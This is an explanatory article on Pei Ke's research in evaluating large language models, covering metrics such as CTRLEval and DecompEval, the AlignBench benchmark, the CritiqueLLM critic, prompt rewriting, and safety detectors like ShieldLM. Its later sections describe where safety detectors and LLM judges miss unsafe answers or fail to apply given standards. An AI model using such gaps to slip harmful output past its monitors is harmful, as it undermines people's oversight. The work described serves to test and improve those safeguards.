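# Pei Ke's research on evaluating and safeguarding large language models

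## Pei Ke's career and early metrics for generated text, 2018 to 2023

Pei Ke (柯沛) is a Chinese researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Much of Ke's work since 2022 concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to prompts. Ke studies how to tell whether their answers are good and how to prevent answers that could do harm.

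Pei Ke took a PhD in computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing under Xiaoyan Zhu and Minlie Huang, then stayed to work with Huang as a postdoctoral researcher in the university's Conversational AI (CoAI) group, according to an undated biography in Ke's own words on *Pei Ke*, a profile page on the conference-talk site Underline. By December 2024 Ke was publishing from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu. Ke has continued to work with Huang since the move. The author page *Pei Ke* in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists 31 papers up to 2026. Huang co-authored 27 of them, and the other four all date from 2026.

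The biography gives Ke's interests as text generation, dialogue systems and sentiment analysis, with no mention of evaluation, and the early papers fit that description. Ke's first paper in the Anthology, from 2018, describes a chatbot model that writes replies with a chosen sentence function, such as a question or a command. First-author papers on training text generators and on sentiment analysis followed in 2019 and 2020. Ke's early work on evaluation was as a co-author. DBLP's bibliography page *Pei Ke* lists Ke as fourth author of CoTK, a 2020 toolkit for developing text generators and comparing them fairly. Ke was also fourth author of a 2022 paper that repaired Distinct, a common measure of variety that divides the number of different words in a text by its length. Distinct penalized long texts because they repeat words more. The repaired version compares the number of different words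 with the number expected for a text of that length.

### How to grade a text automatically

Human judgment is the gold standard for evaluating generated text, but it is too expensive to use every time a model changes. Automatic evaluation therefore aims mainly to produce scores that correlate highly with human ones, as Lan, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in a Chinese-language survey.

Traditional metrics count shared words. BLEU, from 2002, checks how many of the words and short phrases in an output also occur in a reference, a trusted answer written by a person. ROUGE, from 2004, mostly checks how much of the reference appears in the output. If the reference is "The museum closes early on Mondays", the wrong output "The museum closes early on Sundays" shares five of its six words with it, while the correct output "On Monday you need to leave the building sooner than usual" shares only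 two of eleven. More references would help, but nobody can write down all the good answers to an open request such as "continue this story". Reference-free evaluation grades the output against the prompt alone.

A grader can either score one answer by itself, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5 (pointwise grading), or pick the better of two answers (pairwise comparison).

Researchers then test the grader itself by correlating its scores with human scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line; Spearman's and Kendall's look only at whether they put the texts in the same order. It matters a good deal what one correlates. Take three models that each answer two questions, with made-up scores from people and from a metric:

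| Model | Question 1: human / metric | Question 2: human / metric | Average: human / metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| B | 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| C | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |

The averages agree exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. The text-level Pearson correlation is 0, whether computed across all six answers or within each question. This metric would rank the three models perfectly but would be useless for deciding which answers to fix. Ke's two early metrics were tested at the text level, which is harder.

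### CTRLEval: grading by filling in blanks

*CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) addressed controlled text generation, the same family of tasks as Ke's 2018 chatbot. In this task, a model receives some opening words and a label, such as "positive" or "politics", and must write a text that fits both. Two kinds of metric could already score such texts without reference texts. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, gives one overall score and does not use the label. Metrics trained on human ratings or labelled examples can score a specific aspect, but they may overfit their training data and become unreliable on texts from other models.

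CTRLEval needs no training of its own. It relies on PEGASUS, a Google model with 568 million parameters that had already learned to restore missing sentences. Each aspect of quality becomes a set of blanks to fill, and the metric reads off how probable PEGASUS finds the actual text in each blank. The score for an aspect is a weighted sum:

S = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ

where sⱼ is the result on blank j and βⱼ is its weight. The weights add up to 1 for coherence and for attribute relevance. The three aspects fill in this formula differently.

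- For coherence, the metric removes each sentence in turn, and sⱼ is the logarithm of the probability of that sentence given all the others. A sentence with a rare word in it gets more weight, because bland sentences fit almost anywhere.
- For consistency with the opening words there are two blanks. PEGASUS predicts the continuation from the opening, then the opening from the continuation.
- For attribute relevance, the metric adds a short prompt with a gap, such as "It was ___", and compares the label words that could go there. The result for a text that should be positive is P(good) / (P(good) + P(bad)).

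CTRLEval's attribute test weights each prompt's result by the total probability of its label words, on the theory that a prompt where neither word comes naturally is a poor test. In an invented example, one prompt gives "good" a probability of 0.06 and "bad" 0.02, for a result of 0.75. Another gives them 0.005 and 0.015, for a result of 0.25. The label words total 0.08 for the first prompt and 0.02 for the second, so the score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. The real metric uses 72 combinations of prompts and label words for sentiment and 32 for topic.

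No standard test set existed, so Ke and colleagues built one. They used four generators to produce 360 texts with a required sentiment and 960 with a required topic, and crowd workers rated every text from 1 to 5 on each aspect. Each survey included a deliberately damaged text, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who scored it above the others. They then averaged five valid ratings for each text.

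CTRLEval matched human ratings better than every rival metric, but its correlations were modest. On the sentiment texts, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.44 for coherence and 0.32 for consistency, compared with 0.39 and 0.27 for the best alternative. On the topic texts, the figures were 0.24 and 0.23, compared with 0.16 and 0.19. For attribute relevance, its correlation was 0.29 on the sentiment texts and 0.52 on the topic texts. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in human ratings, so the metric's score for any single text is not very reliable. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters, whose agreement was about 0.62 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

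The blanks seem to matter more than the weights. When the researchers kept PEGASUS but gave it text in the format of BARTScore, an earlier metric without blanks, the coherence correlation on topic texts fell from 0.24 to 0.12. Replacing the weights with a plain average lowered it only from 0.24 to 0.23, although the consistency correlation fell more, from 0.23 to 0.19.

CTRLEval ranked two book reviews in the same order as human raters, while a trained sentiment classifier reversed them. Both reviews were supposed to be positive, and the raters gave them 3.8 and 4.6. The classifier scored them almost identically, at 0.9982 and 0.9978, while CTRLEval gave them 0.93 and 0.99. But CTRLEval's scores come without explanations, and its coherence scores are hard to interpret without seeing those of other texts. For example, a well-regarded text in the same paper scored −1.45 for coherence.

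### DecompEval: yes/no questions as evidence

A year later, Ke, Huang and colleagues (2023) counted CTRLEval among the metrics that give a score without evidence for it, and proposed *DecompEval* as a replacement. DecompEval uses FLAN-T5, a newer kind of model that had been through instruction tuning, which means training on tasks written as instructions. FLAN-T5 was trained on about 1,800 such tasks, so it can be asked about a text in plain English. The main experiments used the version with 3 billion parameters. Like CTRLEval, DecompEval requires no training on human scores.

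The procedure has three steps. First, the metric states the quality in question as a yes/no question, for example "Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history?", and puts it together with the text and its context. Second, it asks the same thing about each sentence separately. The model's answer is "yes" if it gives that word a higher probability than "no", and each answer goes into the prompt before the next sentence comes up. Third, with all those questions and answers in view, the model faces the original question about the whole text. The score is

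P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

which is CTRLEval's attribute ratio again, with "yes" and "no" as the label words.

In one test dialogue, a speaker describes a crab feast at a stadium, with 100 gallons of soup. In three sentences, the chatbot expresses surprise at the amount of soup, asks whether the speaker means the Fort-Reno Concert, and says it heard a certain band will play there. When asked whether each sentence was coherent, DecompEval answered yes, no, yes, and it gave the whole reply 0.855 for coherence. Human raters gave it 2.667 on a scale from 1 to 3, or about 0.83 when rescaled to 0 to 1. UniEval, the strongest trained metric of the time, gave it 0.999 and did not indicate any problem. DecompEval's "no" usefully identifies the sentence where the reply changes the subject, but the third sentence passed even though it is about the same concert. The final score is also not the share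 of "yes" answers, which would be 0.67, and nobody can inspect how the model weighs those answers.

The main test for summaries was SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human scores. These are Spearman correlations for individual summaries. Consistency here means agreement with the news article.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
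| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 |
| CTRLEval | 0.217 | 0.301 | 0.132 | 0.196 |
| DecompEval | 0.341 | 0.455 | 0.285 | 0.355 |
| UniEval (trained for this test) | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |

DecompEval outperformed all the untrained metrics. It did slightly better than UniEval on consistency but clearly worse on the other three dimensions. The results were similar on Topical-Chat, a set of 360 chatbot replies. DecompEval did better on groundedness, the reply's agreement with a supplied fact, with a Pearson correlation of 0.65 against UniEval's 0.54. UniEval did better on naturalness, coherence and engagingness.

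DecompEval outperformed UniEval on tasks UniEval had not been trained for. The version of UniEval trained for summaries averaged 0.474 on SummEval but only 0.315 on the chatbot replies, where DecompEval averaged 0.499. The version trained for dialogue averaged 0.577 on dialogue but only 0.305 on summaries, where DecompEval averaged 0.359. The trained metric was still the better choice for a fixed task with plenty of human ratings. DecompEval made sense for new tasks with no ratings yet, which were about to become the norm as LLMs began to answer requests of every kind.

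Most of the metric's accuracy came from using a larger model, and splitting the question up by sentence contributed less. Removing the sentence-level questions lowered the Spearman correlations on Topical-Chat by 0.016 to 0.036, while replacing the 3-billion-parameter model with a 780-million-parameter one cut the coherence figure from 0.435 to 0.165. The sentence-level questions are useful mainly for explaining the score.

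The sentence questions are a decent but fallible explanation of the final score. Ke and colleagues had three graduate students answer 200 of them for each of four qualities, and the model's answers matched the majority answer more than 70% of the time for each quality. Many of the errors involved stock phrases like "That is true.", which pass because they contradict nothing, though people mark them down as empty. The students also rated how well the questions explained the final score, and the averages ranged from 2.67 to 2.84 out of 3.

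The DecompEval paper reports two limits. A person must write the question for each quality by hand, and the group lacked the computing power to test models above 3 billion parameters. The experiments were also mainly in English, and the test texts were short. Summaries in SummEval average about 64 words and replies in Topical-Chat about 23, and CTRLEval's test texts were of similar length. An LLM's answer to a request for advice or code can be many times longer, and its faults may lie in the reasoning that connects the sentences. DecompEval can mark a sentence "no" and CTRLEval can give a lower score, but neither can explain what is wrong with an open-ended answer or how to fix it. Ke's group introduced CritiqueLLM in November 2023 to do this.

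## AlignBench, CritiqueLLM and prompt optimization, 2023 to 2024

A model that critiques open-ended answers needs open-ended questions for training and human-scored answers for testing. CritiqueLLM used AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark from the same month, for testing.

### AlignBench

*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) contains 683 queries in eight categories, including mathematics, professional knowledge, role play, and questions about Chinese characters and culture. Ke is eighth of the 18 authors. Eleven of the others were affiliated with Zhipu AI, which makes the ChatGLM models included in the test.

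The queries came from users of an online chat service and from researchers. To keep the test hard, the group had three chatbots answer the candidate queries, had GPT-4 score the answers, and threw out the half with the highest average scores. Annotators found it too difficult to write reference answers from scratch, so GPT-4 drafted one for each remaining query and the annotators corrected it. For queries that depend on factual knowledge, about two thirds of the total, they also searched the web and recorded the passages that supported the answer.

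In AlignBench, "alignment" mostly means being helpful to someone who writes in Chinese. The scoring rules penalize harmful answers, but the group screened out unsafe and sensitive queries, so few of the remaining queries are likely to elicit such answers.

GPT-4 does the scoring. It first compares the answer with the reference, then gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of several dimensions, and finally an overall score. The dimensions depend on the category. Factual correctness and meeting the user's needs apply everywhere and count most, while creativity matters for writing but not for mathematics. Written rules fix what the overall score means:

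| Score | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Irrelevant, seriously wrong or harmful |
| 3–4 | No serious error, but poor and not what the user needed |
| 5–6 | Roughly meets the request, weak on some dimensions |
| 7–8 | About as good as the reference |
| 9–10 | Clearly better than the reference |

The reference itself counts as an 8.

One test answer shows why scoring separate dimensions can help. A chatbot was asked for the integral of xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n+1). It worked through five cases, added a proof by induction and arrived at a wrong formula. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4 called this a minor error and scored the answer 7. With AlignBench's prompt, it scored the answer 2 for correctness and 2 for meeting the user's needs.

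On average, though, the elaborate prompt made little difference to the scores. Liu and colleagues had people rate 3,200 answers that eight models gave to 400 queries. With the elaborate prompt, GPT-4's scores for single answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.638 with the human ratings, compared with 0.618 with the simpler prompt. When GPT-4 and the raters each preferred one of two answers, they chose the same one 75.3% of the time with the elaborate prompt and 75.1% with the simpler one. For the models' average scores, the correlation was 0.998 with both prompts. The explanations improved more, and annotators preferred those from the full method in 58% of the comparisons that were not ties.

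GPT-4's judgments also depend heavily on the reference answer. One query asked which country bordering China has the highest GDP, and the reference wrongly gave Japan. GPT-4 marked the answer "India" as a factual error, although it answered "India" itself when asked directly. An incomplete reference can also let errors through. A chatbot correctly dated the first modern Olympics to 1896 but added that more than 30 countries took part (the true number was 13). The reference contained only the year, and GPT-4 scored the answer 9.

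In the first ranking of 17 models, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 8.01, ahead of an older GPT-4 at 7.53. The best Chinese model, ChatGLM-Turbo, scored 6.24, just above GPT-3.5's 6.08. Most of the Chinese models' deficit came from logic and mathematics, which make up 30% of the queries but half of the overall score. Baidu's ERNIE Bot came first in Chinese language and culture. GPT-4's lead warrants some caution because GPT-4 also drafted the reference answers and judged the responses.

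Chinese developers adopted AlignBench quickly. Liu and colleagues list ChatGLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi, Baichuan and Abab among the models whose makers used it. *YuLan* (2024), a paper on an open-source model, reported AlignBench scores alongside results from an English test. *COIG-P* (April 2025), which introduced a dataset of Chinese preferences, still used AlignBench as its main benchmark, but with GPT-4o as the judge. The competing models had to be scored again because scores from different judges are hard to compare. The benchmark has probably become too easy. The best model of 2023 already matched the reference score of 8, and models of 2026 are far stronger. A judge that relies on a reference drafted by GPT-4 would have difficulty distinguishing between them.

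### How Ke's group trained CritiqueLLM

GPT-4 was a capable judge, but every call cost money, access could change without notice, and the texts had to be sent to another company. CritiqueLLM was an attempt to get similar judgments from a model that researchers could run themselves. It produces a critique consisting of an explanation and either a score or a choice between two answers.

*CritiqueLLM* changed a good deal between its two versions. The first, from November 2023, focused mainly on model size. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) trained critics with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters and found that larger ones agreed better with people. By June 2024, the paper focused on the training data and had a single critic with 6 billion parameters. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2024) published this version at the ACL conference that August, with Ke as first of 12 authors.

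The data were a problem because GPT-4 grades poorly without a reference. When the group asked it for scores directly, most of them landed near the top or bottom of the scale. A reference and detailed criteria spread them out more sensibly. The published method, Eval-Instruct, therefore starts from the easy task and derives the harder ones from it:

1. GPT-4 grades single answers against a "pseudo reference", a stand-in for a trusted answer.
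2. On one route, GPT-4 combines the critiques of two answers to the same query into a comparison, then rewrites it so that it no longer mentions the reference.
3. On the other route, GPT-4 first removes the reference from each critique and then combines the two into a comparison.
4. Both routes end in a reference-free comparison of the same two answers. If they disagree about the winner, the group drops the case. This removed 7.7% of cases.

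The method's intermediate results also serve as training examples, so it produces four kinds: about 12,100 single grades with a reference, as many without, 6,190 comparisons with a reference, and 5,428 without. The group then fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, an open model from Zhipu AI, on these examples.

Without the filter that dropped contradictory cases, CritiqueLLM's agreement with people on comparisons fell from 70.6% to 66.1% when references were available, while its correlation for single grades hardly changed. The explanations mattered more. A critic trained on the same verdicts without explanations agreed with people on only 60.2% of comparisons, and its correlation for single grades fell from 0.555 to 0.509. Writing the explanation therefore also makes CritiqueLLM's verdict more accurate, whereas the sentence-level questions in DecompEval had mainly made the score easier to understand.

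### Reliable rankings, unreliable single grades

Ke and colleagues tested the critic on human-scored answers from AlignBench. For comparisons, they showed it each pair of answers in both orders and counted a success only if it chose the same answer both times and people agreed with that choice. GPT-4's figure for comparisons with a reference comes from Wizwand's *Pairwise Comparison on AlignBench*, an online list of benchmark results.

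| Test on AlignBench | CritiqueLLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers with reference (Pearson) | 0.555 | 0.629 |
| Single answers without reference (Pearson) | 0.366 | 0.523 |
| Comparisons with reference (agreement) | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Comparisons without reference (agreement) | 58.8% | 70.3% |

CritiqueLLM came fairly close to the GPT-4 of late 2023 when given a reference answer. Without one, it was clearly worse but still ahead of the other open models. The best of these, the much larger Mixtral-8x7B, scored 0.302 on single answers.

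On the average scores of the eight models in the test, however, CritiqueLLM's correlation with human scores was 0.995 with references and 0.954 without. These correlations are much higher than those for single answers because random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose a grader is typically wrong by 2 points on each answer, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The typical error of its average over n answers is then 2/√n, or about 0.13 points for 250 answers. The eight models differed by far more than this. On AlignBench's own scoring, GPT-4 was almost 4 points ahead of the weakest model, a Chinese version of Llama 2.

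In the 2023 version of the paper, the group also tested Baichuan2-13B, a general chatbot, as a judge with no extra training. Its scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.165 on single answers and 0.875 on model averages, so even a poor grader can achieve a high system-level correlation.

This limits what a developer can conclude from the 0.995. CritiqueLLM could rank eight models of very different quality, but a developer might need to compare two versions of one model that differ by only a tenth of a point. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. A grader that overrates long answers will overrate a long-winded model however many answers it grades.

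### Using the critiques to improve answers

Ke and colleagues also wanted the critiques to help models write better answers. They had three models critique ChatGPT's answers to AlignBench queries without reference answers, then had ChatGPT revise its answers using the critiques. GPT-4 scored the revised answers against the references.

| Source of critiques | Overall | Logic | Mathematics | Chinese understanding | Professional knowledge |
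|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 6.385 | 5.318 | 6.160 | 6.000 | 5.824 |
| ChatGPT | 6.300 | 5.045 | 5.760 | 6.063 | 6.353 |
| GPT-4 | 6.545 | 4.455 | 6.200 | 6.563 | 6.588 |
| CritiqueLLM | 6.530 | 5.136 | 6.000 | 5.315 | 6.765 |

CritiqueLLM's critiques raised the overall score of ChatGPT's answers by only 0.145 points, almost as much as GPT-4's critiques did, while ChatGPT's own critiques made the answers slightly worse. With CritiqueLLM's critiques, answers improved in professional knowledge, open-ended questions, role play, writing and basic language tasks, but got worse in logic, mathematics and advanced Chinese. The researchers read the failures and found that CritiqueLLM had made misleading comments about the reasoning. GPT-4's critiques hurt the logic answers even more, so the problem was not unique to small models.

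The group also noticed that strong models had little left to gain from the critiques, while weak models were bad at following them. Ke later returned to this problem with RCO, a critic built around how much its feedback improves an answer.

### Dependence on GPT-4 and bias between judges

GPT-4 wrote the critiques used to train CritiqueLLM and also scored the revised answers in the feedback test. CritiqueLLM is likely to have picked up GPT-4's blind spots along with its skill. If GPT-4 favors a certain style of answer, CritiqueLLM may favor it too, and GPT-4 will then give higher scores to revisions in that style. The correlations with human scores are better evidence because people supplied the standard.

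Judges can also favour text from their own family of models. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that CritiqueLLM has this self-evaluation bias, which earlier research had also found in GPT-4. CritiqueLLM is built on a ChatGLM model, and three of the eight models in its main test were versions of ChatGLM. The bias cannot have been large when references were available, since a strong preference for those three models would have pulled the system-level correlation well below 0.995. It could have been larger without references.

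The group proposes using several judges with different base models, but says that no satisfactory solution exists yet. A panel helps when its members have different biases, and helps less if they all learned to grade from the same model. GPT-4 and CritiqueLLM, for example, have different base models but would largely share the same biases, because CritiqueLLM learned to grade from GPT-4.

CritiqueLLM also did reasonably well on two other sets of comparisons, which it was not trained on. Its judgments matched human ones 50.9% of the time on one set, against 62.3% for GPT-4, and 50.7% on the other, against 51.0% for GPT-4. AUTO-J-Bilingual, a competing model of the same size, reached 49.4% on the test set from its own developers but only 26.0% on AlignBench and 27.6% on the remaining set.

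In a more recent study, five specialized judges each did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general chatbot of similar size to most of them (Biskupski and Kleber, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, March 2026). The models gave yes/no verdicts, for example on whether an answer was harmful or could damage a brand. The best of the five, Granite 3 Guardian, did beat Qwen in four of the six categories Granite was designed for.

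CritiqueLLM was not among the five, and only one of them, Prometheus 2, is the same sort of tool. The other four are safety filters that give a label without an explanation. Prometheus 2 may also have been at a disadvantage, because its training had not prepared it for yes/no verdicts and it normally relies on reference answers. The test was in English, and one person labelled its 534 items. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge trained on one kind of task will beat an ordinary chatbot on another. By 2026, cost, privacy and having a well-defined task are stronger reasons to use a critic like CritiqueLLM than better judgment in general.

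### Black-Box Prompt Optimization

In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO), Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model that rewrites a user's prompt to get better answers from another model. Ke is fourth of the eight authors. The method works on "black box" models such as GPT-4, which outsiders can send text to but cannot retrain.

The training data started from four public collections in which people or GPT-4 had marked one answer to a prompt as better than another. ChatGPT read each prompt with its good and bad answers, described how they differed, and rewrote the prompt so that it would lead to answers more like the good one. This produced about 14,000 pairs of original and improved prompts. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to turn the first into the second by minimizing

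L = −(1/N) Σ log P(xₜ | original prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where x₁ to x_N are the successive pieces of text in the improved prompt. The loss is low when the model finds the improved prompt probable given the original. Once trained, the rewriter no longer needs any example answers, and it works in front of any chatbot.

For example, BPO rewrites "Tell Me About Harry Potter" as a request for a detailed overview of the franchise that covers its origins, main characters, magical world and themes.

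The headline gains of 22% for ChatGPT and 10% for GPT-4 are the win rate minus the loss rate, averaged over four sets of test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. ChatGPT's answers to the rewritten prompts won 54% of the comparisons with its original answers, lost 32% and tied the rest. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude, gave similar margins of 19.3 and 9.2 points. GPT-4's gain came largely from one test set, where its margin was 28 points, compared with 2 to 6 points on the other three.

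Learning from preferences seems to matter, since the margin was only 4.6 points when ChatGPT rewrote the prompts without having seen good and bad answers. On the 7-billion-parameter chatbot Vicuna, BPO performed almost the same as DPO, a standard way of retraining a model on preferences, and using both worked better than either alone.

Both judges were language models, so the size of these gains is less certain than their direction. Liu and colleagues list a preference for long answers among the known biases of such judges, and BPO often adds a request for more detail or explanation. Some of the wins may therefore reflect length more than usefulness.

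Rewriting can also change what the user asked for. Cheng and colleagues report that BPO changed a request for a short essay on the Second World War to a request for a detailed one. It also dropped a passage about dolphins that the user had supplied. In summarization tasks, it tended to rewrite the text to be summarized as well as the instruction. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of long prompts in the training data.

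*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a different weakness in prompt optimization generally. Many systems generate several answers and keep the best or most common one, but most optimizers don't account for this. The prompt that gives the best single answer may not give the best result out of ten, so the paper proposes choosing the prompt and the sampling method together.

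BPO deliberately rewrites some prompts for safety. For example, it changed a question about how to hot-wire a car into one about how to protect a car from theft. The chatbot then receives a harmless question, but doesn't have to recognize the harmful one.

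## Safety detection and jailbreak defense, 2023 to 2024

While Ke was working on critics, colleagues in the CoAI group were building tests of how safe Chinese chatbots are. In 2023 they published Safety-Prompts, a collection of Chinese prompts designed to draw unsafe answers from a chatbot, and InstructSafety, a language model trained for several safety-detection tasks. SafetyBench, from 2024, tests models with multiple-choice questions about safety. Ke did not co-author any of these, but entered this line of work through the four papers below, all with Huang as last author.

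The earliest paper in this section, *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023), showed that language models can write harmful text that standard toxicity classifiers miss because it contains no openly abusive words. Retraining the classifiers on labelled examples of such text made them better at catching it. Ke is second of the seven authors.

### ShieldLM

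A safety detector is a model that labels a chatbot's response to a user as safe or unsafe. Ke is sixth of the 11 authors on *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which first tested existing tools on about 1,800 questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public collection with human safety labels. GPT-4 did best, but it matched the human label only 65.1% of the time, and giving it a general description of what counts as unsafe did not help.

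The researchers then read 50 of the cases where GPT-4 and the human labels disagreed, and found that 42% were disputable. For example, a chatbot might change the subject when a user expresses a prejudiced opinion. That response is safe if the chatbot only has to avoid saying anything harmful itself, but unsafe if it is supposed to object. A detector can't classify such cases correctly until someone specifies which standard applies.

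ShieldLM therefore takes the standard as part of its input. The group collected 14,387 pairs of questions and responses in Chinese and English, with responses from more than a dozen chatbots. Annotators labelled each response safe, unsafe or controversial. They sorted the unsafe ones into six categories:

- toxicity
- bias
- physical and mental harm
- illegal and unethical activities
- privacy and property
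- sensitive topics, such as politics and religion

For each controversial response, the annotator also wrote two rules, a strict one that classifies it as unsafe and a loose one that classifies it as safe. The annotators' instructions give the example of a chatbot that answers "Yes" when asked whether it would kill one person to save five. The loose rule allows reasonable answers to moral dilemmas, while the strict rule treats anything short of a refusal as unsafe.

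The group trained ShieldLM on disputed responses paired with either rule, and it had to give the verdict that matched the rule. A real company's policy would contain many rules, most of them irrelevant to any one response, so the group added rules about other kinds of dispute to about half of the training examples. ShieldLM then had to learn which rule applied. It was less accurate when trained with too many or too few irrelevant rules.

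GPT-4 wrote the explanations in the training data, but people had already supplied the verdicts and rules. This is a safer use of GPT-4 than in CritiqueLLM, which learned both its explanations and its verdicts from GPT-4.

ShieldLM gives its verdict first and its explanation second. Putting the explanation first lowered accuracy, even though that order would let the model reason before deciding. On the group's own test set, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 85.8%, about the same as with no explanations at all (85.6%), and on one outside test set it fell by almost 16 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model could not fully reproduce GPT-4's analysis, and that its flawed version led it to the wrong verdict. Training on explanations clearly helped ShieldLM, but the explanation that a user reads cannot be the reasoning behind the verdict, because ShieldLM writes it afterward.

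### How accurate ShieldLM was

The group built ShieldLM on Qwen-14B-Chat, a 14-billion-parameter chatbot. The group then measured the share of responses that ShieldLM and other detectors labelled correctly on four test sets.

| Detector | Own test set | DiaSafety | Red Team | Implicit Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM | 89.3% | 71.6% | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4 | 79.2% | 67.8% | 82.7% | 73.8% |
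| Qwen-14B-Chat | 77.3% | 56.2% | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 68.6% | 61.5% | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 53.1% | 63.8% | 55.3% | 44.2% |

The three outside sets are the better test, though two of them come from papers that Huang co-authored. Implicit Toxicity is the data from Wen and Ke's paper. ShieldLM's lead on the outside sets is smaller than on its own test set, and part of it depends on a few rules that the researchers wrote for each outside set to settle disputed cases. They gave these rules to ShieldLM, GPT-4 and Qwen. Without the rules, ShieldLM's accuracy on Red Team fell to 76.8%, below GPT-4's 82.0%, but it stayed ahead of GPT-4 on the other two sets.

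ShieldLM's clearest advantage is in following rules. On the disputed cases in its own test set, it gave the required verdict 93.4% of the time under strict rules and 88.6% under loose ones. GPT-4 did so 50.0% of the time under strict rules and 87.1% under loose ones. GPT-4's judgments were fairly lenient by default and often stayed lenient under strict rules.

The group also tested ShieldLM in a realistic setting by using it to measure the safety of the chatbot ChatGLM3-6B. The chatbot answered 420 hostile questions from Safety-Prompts. People and models then labelled each answer twice, once under eight loose rules and once under eight strict ones. The counts in the last two columns below are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' reported percentages and accuracy figures.

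| Grader | Rated safe, loose rules | Rated safe, strict rules | Unsafe answers found, loose | Unsafe answers found, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2% | 74.3% | 41 | 108 |
| ShieldLM | 88.8% | 78.1% | 28 of 41 | 76 of 108 |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 86.4% | 9 of 41 | 48 of 108 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.9% | 52.3% | 13 of 41 | 65 of 108 |

Changing the rules moved the human score by 16 points, even though the answers stayed the same. A statement such as "this chatbot is 90% safe" therefore means little without the standard used to judge safety.

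The table also shows why a detector needs checking answer by answer. Under loose rules, GPT-3.5's overall score was closer than ShieldLM's to the human score, but only because it wrongly flagged about 25 safe answers while finding just 13 of the 41 unsafe ones. ShieldLM found more than twice as many unsafe answers, though it still missed roughly three in ten under either standard.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ShieldLM may fail when judging a response requires expert knowledge, for example to tell whether a chatbot has described a law correctly or whether a biology procedure is safe. It also does not cover manipulation or power seeking, which they leave to future work. Its six categories cover harmful content in a single response, but a model seeking power might never write anything that looks harmful by itself.

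### Safety judges since ShieldLM

In 2026, language models used as safety judges still had difficulty applying someone else's standard. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges, three of them built for the purpose. The judges mostly graded users' requests, and they did as well with no definition of safety as with a conventional one. The researchers then changed the definition so that, in one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sex was unsafe. In another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on a multilingual set of requests, but they changed only about 5%.

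The judges could understand the new definitions. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Safety training seems to have given the word "unsafe" a fixed meaning for the judges.

The study did not include ShieldLM, whose training on opposite rules targets this weakness. ShieldLM's results with strict rules suggest that the approach works for borderline responses. However, the 2026 definitions went further and also reversed the verdict on clear cases. ShieldLM might not have followed them either, because its training rules covered only disputed responses.

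Judges also disagree with each other. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six general-purpose models grade answers in six languages on six criteria, including refusal, helpfulness and adequate warnings. ShieldLM was not one of the judges. The judges were fairly reliable on violence and other obvious harms, but much less so on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of that advice unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not be giving it, while the other judges were more lenient. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right. But ShieldLM's developers expected trouble in this kind of expert field, and a chatbot's safety score there could depend largely on the choice of judge.

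The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also uses a third label for disputed cases, in a much larger system. Its detectors cover 119 languages and label text safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. ShieldLM's annotators had identified disputed cases by hand, but the Qwen Team trained pairs of models, one stricter than the other, and labeled text controversial when the two disagreed. This allowed a training set of 1.19 million examples, though people might not disagree about the same cases as the models.

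The right mode depends heavily on the test. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode on one set of user prompts, but 76.0 and 91.4 on another. Scores are out of 100 and account for both missed unsafe items and false alarms. The Qwen Team's averages use the better mode for each test, which slightly overstates the system's performance because a real user must choose a mode in advance. The team did not compare Qwen3Guard with ShieldLM. Qwen3Guard is simpler to set up, but developers can't give it new rules in plain words, as they can with ShieldLM.

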